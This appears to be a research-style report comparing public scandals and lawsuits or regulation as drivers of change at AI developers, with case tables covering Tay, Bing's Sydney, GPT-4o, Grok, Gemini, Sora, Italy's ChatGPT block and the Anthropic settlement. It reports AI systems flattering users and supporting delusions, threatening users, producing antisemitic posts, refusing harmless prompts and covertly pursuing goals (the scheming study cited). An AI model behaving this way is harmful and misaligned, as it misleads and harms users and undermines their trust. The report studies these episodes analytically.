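# Viral Incidents and Slow Litigation as Drivers of Change in AI Developers' Behavior

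## What counts as a viral incident, a legal route and a change in behavior?

In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing a ChatGPT update four days after starting to release it, amid what VentureBeat (2025) described as widespread reports that the chatbot had become excessively flattering. The copyright suit that The New York Times filed against OpenAI in 2023 still had no ruling in November 2026, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

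Publicity and law are two of the main ways outsiders press an AI developer to change its behavior. Publicity works through the losses a company suffers when users, staff, investors, advertisers or politicians turn against it. Law works through orders, damages and fines, and the fear of them. Speed alone is a poor basis for comparing the two, because a fast change may be small or short-lived, and a slow case may end without changing the product.

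### The terms

A viral incident is a failure or misuse of an AI system that spreads widely within hours or days and that the public links to a named product. Shaffer Shane (2023), in *AI incidents and 'networked trouble'*, examines one from September 2020. A Twitter user posted two long images, each with Barack Obama's face at one end and Senator Mitch McConnell's at the other, to see which face Twitter's automatic cropping would keep. It kept McConnell's both times. Other users repeated the test with their own pictures, including some of cartoon characters, and Twitter later announced that it would abandon the cropping algorithm. Shaffer Shane attributes the spread to a format that anyone could copy and to screenshots that still made sense when newspapers reprinted them. If that is right, a failure that outsiders cannot reproduce or capture in an image is much less likely to go viral, even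 if it is serious.

The legal route covers private lawsuits, such as the Times's suit, and regulatory enforcement, which means investigations, orders and fines by a public authority under existing law. It excludes new legislation.

A patch is a narrow change that stops the reported behavior, such as a filter, a usage limit or a return to an earlier version. A structural change alters how a developer builds, tests, releases or oversees its systems. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two patches made during the ChatGPT episode: a quick edit to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and then a full return to the previous version. OpenAI also promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch, and to add tests for sycophancy (the habit of telling users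 what they want to hear) to its checks before release. Those are structural changes, if OpenAI carried them out. They may still not fix the problem. Researchers told Fortune (2025) that fully addressing sycophancy would take more substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

A hidden risk is a danger or failure that people outside the developer cannot observe or cannot trace to the developer. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a credit-scoring model that penalizes people in certain postcodes. No single claimant can afford to pursue the harm, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern. Near misses, which are failures that could have caused serious harm but did not, also easily stay hidden because nobody outside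 the developer has an injury to report.

### How a lawsuit proceeds

A plaintiff begins a US civil case by filing a complaint, in which they describe the injury, explain how the defendant caused it and ask for a remedy. US Courts' *Civil Cases* describes the remedy as either money or an order to stop the harmful conduct. The defendant generally has 21 days to answer. A company doesn't have to change its product at this point, though it may decide to.

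A judge can force a change early in a lawsuit in two ways, according to the US Courts guide for journalists. In an emergency, the judge can issue a temporary restraining order for at most 14 days, even before the company knows of the suit. A preliminary injunction requires notice to the company and can last until a hearing or sometimes until after the trial. To get either order, plaintiffs normally have to show, among other things, that they are likely to win and that money could not repair the harm later.

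The company usually responds first with a motion to dismiss. It may argue that the law recognizes no such claim, or that the plaintiff lacks standing because they cannot show a connection to the matter and harm from it. Standing is an obstacle for anyone worried about a hidden risk, since people can hardly prove harm they don't know about. Denying the motion lets the case continue but does not require the company to change its product.

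The next stage is discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant internal documents and its witnesses answer questions under oath. The court compels disclosure at this stage but does not order changes to the product. The public does not automatically see the material, because it is not part of the trial record until a party uses it. Some of it becomes public through court filings. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that unsealed records in the Times case showed OpenAI's head of ChatGPT writing that publishers faced an "existential threat". Companies also dispute what they must hand over. According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, the Times and other publishers asked the judge in July 2026 to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting chat logs and concealing search tools for two years.

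After discovery, either side may ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial because no factual dispute remains and the law clearly favors one side. The Times case had reached this stage in November 2026. Most suits never reach a jury. Of the 355,243 federal civil cases that ended in the year to September 2025, 1,462, or 0.4 percent, ended during trial, according to US Courts' *Table C-5*. One Florida district accounted for more than 148,000 of the closures, but excluding it raises the share only to 0.7 percent. The cases that reached trial took a median of 30.7 months. In the year to June 2026, the median time from filing to civil trial was 38.4 months in the Southern District of New York, where the Times sued, and 29.9 months in Northern California, home to several leading AI developers, according to US Courts.

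Many of the rest end in a settlement, an agreement that closes the case without a ruling, often on confidential terms. A settlement is a choice, though one made under threat, and it may include product changes that outsiders never learn about. White & Case's *AI meets the gavel*, a law firm's survey of US litigation over generative AI, notes that the parties in one of the leading wrongful death cases have settled in principle without disclosing the terms.

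If a case goes to trial, the plaintiff has to show that its account is more likely true than not. If the plaintiff wins, the company may have to pay damages, but only a permanent injunction forces it to change the product. The losing side may appeal, and a higher court can suspend the order while it considers the case.

### How a regulatory investigation proceeds

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can open an investigation after letters from consumers, questions from Congress or articles in the press. Investigations are generally non-public until the agency files a formal complaint (FTC, 2025). During this phase the agency can demand documents, testimony and written answers. The company must comply or challenge the demand, but it does not have to change its product.

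Once the FTC has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law, it can issue a complaint. The company may settle by signing a consent order, without admitting liability, and the FTC normally takes 30 days of public comment before deciding whether to make the order final. If the company contests the complaint, the case goes before an administrative law judge, then to the full Commission on appeal, and then to a federal court of appeals. A final order generally binds the company 60 days after the FTC serves it, unless the agency or a court suspends it, and each later violation can bring a penalty. To stop the conduct sooner, the FTC can ask a federal court for an injunction while its own proceeding continues.

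European procedure is similar. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the European Commission moves from requests for information to a formal investigation, a preliminary finding and a final decision. In that decision, it can order a platform to change its practices and fine it up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover (Peers 2026). The Commission can also impose interim measures before the final decision, as NYU's *Digital Services Act Decoded #1* explains. A platform can avoid a fine by offering commitments, which become binding once the Commission accepts them. The Chinese retailer AliExpress did this in June 2025, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments on the DSA*.

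In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom makes an initial assessment, investigates, and issues a provisional notice before its final decision. Bristows' *Enforcement under the Online Safety Act* notes that a company can respond to that notice by acting on Ofcom's concerns. This is a natural time for a company to change voluntarily, since it knows the case against it and has not yet been penalized.

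### The four dates

Four dates make cases comparable: when the failure began, when the public learned of it, when the developer first changed something, and when a court or regulator finished. The ChatGPT failure began when OpenAI released the update on April 24, 2025, and complaints spread within days. OpenAI edited the system prompt late on April 27 and started the full rollback the next day. This case has no fourth date because no court or regulator ordered the rollback. The Times suit has no fourth date yet because the case is unfinished. Its first date is harder to establish because the alleged copying took place out of public view, while OpenAI was training its models.

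How quickly a developer or court appears to respond depends on which date the count starts from. A developer that leaves a known failure alone for a year, then fixes it two days after a newspaper finds out, looks fast unless the count starts when the failure did. Similarly, a lawsuit may be filed long after the injury, so the time from filing to judgment can understate how long the people harmed waited.

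### Why the order of events does not prove cause

A change that follows a public outcry may have another cause, because a company under public attack usually faces legal threats in the same week, from injured users' lawyers or from officials who saw the same news. White & Case describe this overlap with AI-generated sexual images, where people depicted in them are suing developers while a bipartisan coalition of state attorneys general is asking whether the companies are doing enough to prevent such material.

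LinkedIn's change to its advertising shows how hard it is to separate the effects of campaigning from those of legal pressure. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) reports that the platform announced steps to comply with EU rules on targeted advertising after receiving only a request for information, which a civil society complaint had prompted. LinkedIn also faced a possible fine before it made the announcement. If the request had stayed secret, an observer might have credited the campaigners alone. This mistake is more likely in the United States, where the FTC usually keeps its early inquiries private, so the absence of a visible legal threat is weak evidence that none existed.

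The opposite error is also possible. A company may change its product the week after someone sues because the lawsuit made the evening news, or it may have been preparing a patch before anyone complained. OpenAI attributes its rollback to "internal signals, including user feedback", so it is unclear how much the public ridicule contributed. A company's own explanation is useful evidence, but the company has an interest in presenting a retreat as the result of good monitoring.

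Better evidence comes from internal messages that show what managers feared when they decided, or from comparing similar failures that each drew only one kind of pressure. The content of the change can also help, since a developer that adopts the exact terms a regulator proposed was probably not reacting to social media alone.

### What incident databases record

Studies that go beyond single cases mostly rely on incident databases, which are public collections of reported AI failures. The best known is the AI Incident Database, where volunteers submit reports and editors review them. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) explains that it was modeled on aviation, where shared accident records helped make flying safer. But aviation has specialist investigators who establish what went wrong, while the AI database relies mainly on press reports, which seldom contain enough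 technical detail for another developer to avoid the same mistake.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, runs a larger, more automated collection that uses language models to sort news articles. When Mengesha and colleagues compared the two in 2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and a further 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to harm. The totals are not directly comparable because the OECD system groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a story that returns to the news weeks later can appear as a second incident. This would tend to inflate the count for scandals that newspapers follow longest.

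A failure enters either collection only if someone detects the harm, recognizes AI as the cause and keeps a record, and that record reaches a person who reports it. Mengesha and colleagues rate shocking US chatbot output that goes viral as highly likely to be included, and bias cases pursued in court as moderately likely. Slow, diffuse harms are seldom included. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of incidents involving children, likewise finds that its sources favor "acute, legally visible, and socially alarming events" over gradual ones such as emotional dependency.

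Because entries depend largely on news coverage, the databases contain few failures that went unpublicized. This is a serious defect when comparing publicity with law, since researchers need those cases to measure what publicity adds. Lawsuits and settlements that no reporter noticed are likely to be missing too. A rising number of reports also doesn't show that developers are behaving worse. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that reports increase when AI attracts more attention, even as familiar failures stop being news.

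The gap is probably widest for technical safety failures. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for real cases of AI systems covertly pursuing goals their users did not set, argues that the press prefers novel and emotive stories with a human victim, and that most scheming incidents so far have had no such victim. Reports can also take weeks or months to enter a database, so an entry's date does not show when the failure began or when the public first heard of it.

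## How quickly have AI developers reacted to public scandals, and what did they change?

Incident databases hold few unpublicized failures, so individual cases are a better guide to what a developer does once a failure becomes public. Eight of the ten cases below led to a change, mostly within a week, and nearly all of the first changes were patches. People remember scandals that led to a change more easily than ones that didn't, so developers probably ignore more than two in ten.

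The day counts start when the failure spread widely or a news outlet exposed it, and end with the developer's first change. Most start dates are judgments and could be off by a day or two.

| Case | Public notice | Days to first change | First change | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Tay | March 23–24, 2016 | 1 or less | Patch: chatbot taken offline | Never relaunched, apart from a brief accident |
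| Meta's BlenderBot 3 | August 2022 | No comparable change | None: demo stayed online | Meta defended it |
| Bing's "Sydney" conversations | About February 13, 2023 | About 4 | Patch: 5 turns per session, 50 a day | Weakened to 20 and 200 by March 25 |
| Taylor Swift deepfakes (Microsoft Designer) | January 24–25, 2024 | 5 at most | Patch: stronger prompt filter | Similar misuse continued with other tools |
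| Gemini's images of people | February 20–21, 2024 | 1 or 2 | Patch: feature paused | Restored from August 2024 with a new model |
| Flattering GPT-4o update | April 25–27, 2025 | 2 at most | Patch: prompt edit, then rollback | Structural change promised, partly confirmed |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | July 8, 2025 | Same day | Patch: posts deleted, instructions edited | New Grok scandal in early 2026 |
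| Grok's "spicy" video setting | August 5, 2025 | No comparable change | None: setting stayed | Still in use in July 2026 |
| Meta's chatbot rules for minors | August 14, 2025 | Before publication; 15 for the chatbots | Patch: passages deleted, then new training | Extended to a suspension of teenagers' access to AI characters |
| Sora's use of real likenesses | Early October 2025 | About 5 from launch; 16 for Martin Luther King Jr. | Patch: user controls, then a block on King | Extended to other estates and performers |

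### Withdrawals, caps and filters

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Users soon got it to post racist messages, and Microsoft suspended the account after more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft apologized and blamed a coordinated attack by a subset of users. The company said it had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested the bot, but had overlooked this attack. It promised to bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. Tay reappeared briefly by accident on March 30 and never returned after that.

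Microsoft lost little by shutting Tay down, because Tay was an experiment about a day old. In its apology for Tay, Microsoft mentioned XiaoIce, its Chinese chatbot with about 40 million users, but announced no change to it.

Microsoft had more at stake in February 2023, when it was using a chatbot to make its Bing search engine a rival to Google. Users and reporters published conversations in which the chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened people or declared its love for them. The best-known conversation appeared in The New York Times on February 16. The next day Microsoft limited users to 5 turns (a question and its reply) per session and 50 per day, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023). Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. It could impose the cap without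 inconveniencing most customers because, according to the same source, the vast majority found their answers within 5 turns and only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages.

Microsoft's cap on Bing chats kept users out of the long conversations in which the model's replies went wrong, but it didn't change the model itself. Microsoft began raising the limits the following week, when it also announced in *The new Bing and Edge* that it would test a setting for the chatbot's tone. By March 25 the limits were 20 turns per session and 200 a day, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023). It's hard to tell from outside whether Microsoft had fixed the problem by then, since a company might also raise a limit because its critics have lost interest.

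The Swift deepfakes were a different kind of failure, in which people used a product to harm someone else. In late January 2024, sexually explicit AI images of the singer spread on X. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traced them to 4chan and a Telegram channel whose members were using Microsoft's image generator, Designer. Microsoft first said it was investigating. By the following Monday, it had reportedly strengthened the filter on users' text prompts (SiliconANGLE, 2024). X temporarily blocked searches for Swift's name, but users could get around the block with quotation marks, and searches were working normally by Tuesday (Newsday, 2024).

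Microsoft's filter probably made Designer harder to abuse, but people making such images had many alternatives. *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio) describes a man who had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone. One developer's patch can stop a failure that only its own product produces, such as Bing's outbursts, but it does much less against misuse that people can carry out with other tools.

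### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o episode is the best test of whether a scandal can lead to structural change, because OpenAI publicly explained how the update got through its checks and which rules it would change.

OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding answers that score well on several signals. For the April 2025 update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when staff assessed it separately.

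Before releasing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI ran automated tests, checked the model's safety, had experienced employees use it and tried it on a small number of users. The automated test results were generally good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the release process included no test for it. Managers had to decide whether the testers' unease outweighed the favorable results, and they released the update.

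OpenAI reported in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Users complained about flattery, and VentureBeat reported that some also said ChatGPT was supporting delusions. OpenAI first made a quick edit to the system prompt. The full rollback then took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid introducing new faults.

The changes to the release rules went further. Previously, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but used the results more to track progress than to block launches. Under the new rules, indirect measurements or testers' impressions would be enough to block a launch over such behavior, even when the user trial looked good. That rule could have stopped the April update, so OpenAI had at least identified the decision that went wrong.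 Its other commitments were looser. It would add a volunteer test phase "in some cases" and publish known limitations even with small updates.

Some evidence suggests that the changes lasted. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its technical report included sycophancy scores, and the main model's score was roughly a third of GPT-4o's. So OpenAI had built a test and was still using it three months later. Outsiders rarely learn about versions that a developer decides not to release, so they can't easily confirm that testers gained the power to stop a launch.

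Public pressure soon pushed OpenAI in the opposite direction. When it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, users who missed the older model's warmth protested, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. Several lawsuits over users' deaths involve GPT-4o, although the restored version was not the April update.

### Promises that failed, and scandals that changed little

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made structural promises in May 2025 after its chatbot Grok inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated answers. The company blamed an unauthorized edit to the system prompt. It promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and monitor Grok around the clock. On July 8, less than two months later, Grok posted a barrage of antisemitic comments, some praising Adolf Hitler.

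xAI deleted posts the same day and removed an instruction telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Outsiders could see that edit because xAI had kept its promise to publish the prompts. The promised review and monitoring, however, had not prevented the posts. The company apologized on July 12 and blamed a faulty code update.

The US government still did business with xAI after the scandal. Days after the posts, xAI announced a defense contract worth up to $200 million, according to The Star's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025), an Associated Press report. Officials had presumably negotiated the contract before the scandal, but they went ahead with it.

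The next Grok scandal produced even less change. In August 2025, The Verge reported that the "spicy" setting of Grok's new video generator had produced topless clips of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. xAI kept the setting, and Grok's sexualized images of other people became an international scandal in early 2026. In July 2026, Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) summarized an account by the news site Court Watch of people on X still often using "spicy mode" to manipulate photographs of women.

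In August 2022, Meta's research chatbot BlenderBot 3 repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories and false claims about the 2020 US election. Meta kept the public demonstration online and argued that it needed such conversations to improve the system. Before they started, users had accepted a warning that the chatbot might give untrue or offensive answers.

Tay produced material similar to BlenderBot's and went offline in about a day. Tay was posting to the public under Microsoft's name, while BlenderBot was answering one person at a time behind a disclaimer. Meta could treat the offensive answers as research results. xAI was advertising risqué material as a feature, so withdrawing it would have meant giving up part of what it was selling. Publicity probably has the least effect on developers in either position.

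### Meta's rules for minors and Sora's likenesses

Meta responded to a scandal in August 2025 with changes that it expanded over the next five months. On August 14, Reuters reported that internal Meta guidelines had allowed chatbots to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversations. Meta had already deleted the passages after Reuters asked about them. On August 29, it announced that it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and to avoid discussing self-harm, suicide and disordered eating with them. It also limited which AI characters teenagers could use. In January 2026, it announced that it would suspend all access to the characters for teenagers while it built a new version.

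Publicity alone doesn't explain those later steps. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry the day after the Reuters report, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies within two weeks. But Meta made its first deletion before the story was published, so the prospect of publication seems to have been enough to prompt it. The episode also depended on a leak, because a parent who saw a disturbing conversation could not have known that Meta's own rules permitted it.

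OpenAI released its video app Sora on September 30, 2025. Living people could decide whether others could put them in videos, but historical figures had no such protection, and users soon made degrading clips of Martin Luther King Jr. Within about five days, OpenAI gave users finer control over how others used their likenesses. It paused videos of King on October 16 at his estate's request and let representatives of other historical figures opt out. On October 20, after the actor Bryan Cranston's likeness had appeared in Sora videos without permission, OpenAI promised stronger protections in a joint statement with Cranston and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

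The opt-out did more than fix one set of videos, but families still had to object themselves. King's estate and the actors' union could also threaten legal action, so the case is weak evidence of the effect of ridicule or outrage alone.

### From Gemini's images to the "woke AI" order

Users and politicians can disagree about what counts as a failure. Twitter dropped its cropping algorithm after users complained that it favored white faces. In February 2024, Google faced the opposite complaint about its Gemini chatbot, which had drawn the American Founding Fathers as Black, Asian and Native American men. Critics including Musk called the company "woke", and Google paused the image tool on February 22 (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

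Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained the failure a day later in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that engineers had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, so that someone asking for football players would not get only one ethnicity, but had failed to account for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become more cautious than they intended and was refusing harmless prompts, he wrote. Google promised to test the feature extensively before restoring it. It began restoring the feature six months later, first for paying users and with a newer image model.

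Some of Donald Trump's allies rejected this account. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the result "100% intentional", according to The Star. Google had tuned the model deliberately, but it is unlikely to have wanted the historical errors, which embarrassed it within weeks of launch. Without tuning, Google would have risked the older complaint, because untuned image generators tend to favor lighter-skinned people.

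Critics then took the issue into government. On July 23, 2025, 17 months after the pause, Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). He did not name Gemini, but his first example was a major AI model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The Star traces the ideas behind the order to Trump's AI adviser David Sacks and other investors, and much of their anger to the Gemini images. This is strong evidence that the scandal helped to produce the order, though the order's supporters were also campaigning more broadly against diversity programs.

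The order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless a user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. A developer can meet the second principle by disclosing the model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. If a developer breaks the contract and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the developer for removing the system.

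Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, considers the order "pretty light touch", because a company can comply by disclosing how it guides its model. Jim Secreto, a former Biden administration official, thinks the money at stake will push companies to censor themselves. Chilson is right about the text, which prohibits no particular answer, but developers may still censor their models to avoid a dispute if they are unsure what an official will count as ideological. OpenAI said it believed ChatGPT already met the requirements, so the order may have changed little at the company.

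The order has since become part of routine purchasing. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), guidance from the White House budget office (OMB), requires agencies to put the principles into new contracts for language models. The Energy Department told its contracting officers how to do this in *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026), more than two years after Google paused the feature.

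In July 2026 the FTC proposed taking a similar position under consumer protection law, which applies to many companies besides government suppliers. Rozen and Godoy (2026) reported in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminatory answers may be breaking the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC (2026) argued that federal law overrides Colorado's AI act where the two conflict, and invited comments until July 31. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) objected in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. A developer could therefore face pressure to remove a safeguard it added after a scandal over bias.

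### From deepfakes to the Take It Down Act

The White House also responded to the Swift images within days. Press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre said the administration was "alarmed", CJR reported. On January 30, 2024, senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act, a bill to let victims of sexual deepfakes sue.

The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed the following year, is less directly connected to Swift. Senator Ted Cruz first introduced it in 2024, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). Cruz campaigned for it with teenage victims, including a Texas girl whose family had struggled to get Snapchat to remove fake nude images of her. The Swift scandal probably made Congress more receptive, but the bill might well have advanced without it.

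The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires platforms to give people a way to request removal and to take the images down within 48 hours of a valid request. Trump signed it in May 2025, and platforms had a year to prepare. The FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints and began enforcing the removal rules on May 19, 2026, almost 28 months after the Swift images spread.

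The week before, the agency had sent reminders to 15 large companies, including Microsoft and X. It then warned 12 "nudify" services, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, that they appeared to be violating the Act. Each violation could cost up to $53,088, according to the FTC. The services allegedly had no process for requesting removal, so a service could apparently resolve that charge by adding one and keep offering its tool. The removal rules apply once an image is online and a victim has found it, and do not require developers to build generators that refuse to make it.

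In September, the FTC was still asking victims to report platforms that had not acted within 48 hours (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). By then, it appears that the FTC had not sued any platform under the Act.

Criminal prosecutors have moved faster. The first person convicted under the Act, the Ohio man with the many AI tools on his phone, received a 15-year sentence for crimes that also included threats of violence. His devices held over 3,000 abuse images, some real and some made with AI, according to 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. Raw Story reported that by July 2026 Court Watch had identified three successful federal prosecutions, each of a man who had targeted several women. Court Watch doubted that the law would do as much about isolated cases, in which a former boyfriend or classmate makes images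 of one person, while AI models that can produce them remain available.

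## What have lawsuits and regulators changed, and how long did it take?

Judges and regulators can act quickly to stop something or preserve evidence, but they are slow to decide who is right. Italy's privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline within two weeks of a data leak, while The New York Times has waited almost three years for a ruling on whether OpenAI could train on its articles.

Legal cases can cost a developer money, require it to act differently, or lead it to change early because it expects trouble. The table separates these effects. Times run from the filing of a suit or a regulator's first formal step, except for Rite Aid, which the FTC investigated in private.

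| Case | Time taken | Money paid | Conduct ordered or agreed | Conduct changed in anticipation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic (copyright, August 2024) | 23 months to final approval of a settlement | $1.5 billion | Destruction of pirated files | Anthropic began buying and scanning print books before the suit |
| New York Times v. OpenAI (copyright, December 2023) | No fair use ruling after 35 months | None | Retention of ChatGPT logs for over four months | Possibly some licensing deals |
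| Getty Images v. Stability AI (copyright, UK, January 2023) | About 34 months to judgment, then an appeal | None | None | Stability blocked certain prompts |
| ACLU v. Clearview AI (facial recognition, May 2020) | 2 years to a settlement | Little; a separate case gave victims shares | No sales to most private companies | Clearview said it would cancel private accounts |
| Italy's block on ChatGPT (March 2023) | 4 weeks | None | Notices, opt-outs and an age check | OpenAI extended many of the changes across Europe |
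| Italy's fine on OpenAI (January 2024) | 9 months to the fine, 26 to its annulment | None in the end | A media campaign, also annulled | Unclear |
| FTC v. Rite Aid (facial recognition, December 2023) | 41 months after Rite Aid had stopped | None | Five-year ban, deletion of images and models | Rite Aid stopped when Reuters investigated |

### Orders that worked within days

On March 20, 2023, a bug exposed some ChatGPT users' conversations and some subscribers' payment details. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened a case after press reports of the bug, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On March 30 it barred OpenAI from processing Italian users' data until the company complied with privacy law, as AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reported the next day. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy, and its chief executive,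 Sam Altman, said the company would "of course defer," according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

The Garante and OpenAI met by video on April 5, and six days later the regulator set nine conditions in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had until April 30 to meet seven of them. It had to explain on its website how it trained models on personal data, and let people object. If ChatGPT made false statements about a person, OpenAI had to offer a way to correct them, or to erase the data if correction was technically impossible. It also had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal ground for training on their data, and screen out minors by asking users their age. DW reported that ChatGPT was back in Italy by April 28. OpenAI made many of the changes across Europe, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's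 Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*.

The Garante could move this quickly because its president may act alone in an emergency. The other commissioners ratified the order nine days later. The order was provisional, so the regulator did not have to finish its investigation first. OpenAI could also comply easily by blocking access from Italy, and losing its Italian users gave it a strong reason to negotiate.

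Italy's order blocking ChatGPT came quickly, but the next day Wery (2023) objected in *ChatGPT interdit en Italie* that it was thinly reasoned and missed the basic questions that AI raises under European data protection law. No judge tested that criticism, because OpenAI negotiated instead of challenging the block in court.

A fast block also works less well on a company that doesn't need the country's users. In early 2025 the Garante restricted two Chinese companies that ran the chatbot DeepSeek, which had gained millions of downloads in days, according to the regulator's annual report, Garante (2026). Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the ban as still in force more than a year later because the companies had not engaged with the rules. The Garante got DeepSeek out of Italy but doesn't seem to have changed how DeepSeek works.

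Ireland's Data Protection Commission had more influence over what models learn from. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, easier ways to object, filters on its models' output and measures to remove identifying details. In August 2024 the commission asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended the next month. The Cross-Border Data Forum cites both cases as proof that regulators can reshape AI companies without fining them. Both are also rare examples of officials changing a company's training data before or soon after training began, when it is easiest to change.

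In the Times case, the publishers feared that OpenAI was deleting evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles. On May 13, 2025, US Magistrate Judge Ona Wang abruptly ordered the company to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, so the order overrode a privacy commitment to a huge number of people uninvolved in the lawsuit. OpenAI objected and lost. Its duty to keep new logs ended on September 26.

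Wang could act in a day because the parties were already before her and she was not ruling on copyright, but the suit was more than 16 months old by then.

### The pirated books

The largest payment so far came from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot. It had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries, and had also bought print books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued the company in August 2024.

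Anthropic relied on fair use, a US rule that permits some copying without the owner's permission. Courts weigh several factors, including whether the copier made something new and whether the result harms the market for the original. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training on lawfully acquired books was "quintessentially transformative" and therefore fair use. Downloading and keeping pirated copies was a separate infringement that the later training did not excuse (Ryan, Baptista and Lee, 2026, *AI Litigation Roundup*).

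In July 2025 Alsup let the three authors sue on behalf of other owners of the pirated books. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement, so Anthropic faced a theoretical maximum of over $70 billion for roughly 482,000 books. It agreed to settle about six weeks after the ruling.

Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion to settle, or about $3,000 per book, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Authors or publishers had claimed 91 percent of the books by the time a second judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026. She rejected objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers' fees too high, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026). About 350 authors opted out, some of them to sue separately. According to the settlement's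 official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, the first payments, covering about 70 percent of each award, should go out in the week of November 23, 2026. That is 27 months after the authors sued.

The settlement also requires Anthropic to destroy the files it downloaded from the pirate libraries and any copies made from them, unless it has a legal duty to keep them. It does not require Anthropic to delete or retrain a model. Anthropic said when it settled that it had not used the pirated works in any commercial model it released, while the Associated Press says they were used to train Claude. Even if they were, destroying the files won't remove what Claude learned from them.

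Anthropic made its most useful change before anyone sued. According to Alsup's ruling, the company became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons". In February 2024 it hired a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project to find another way to obtain books. Both details suggest that fear of the law caused the change, though Anthropic still kept the pirated copies.

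### The Times and Getty cases

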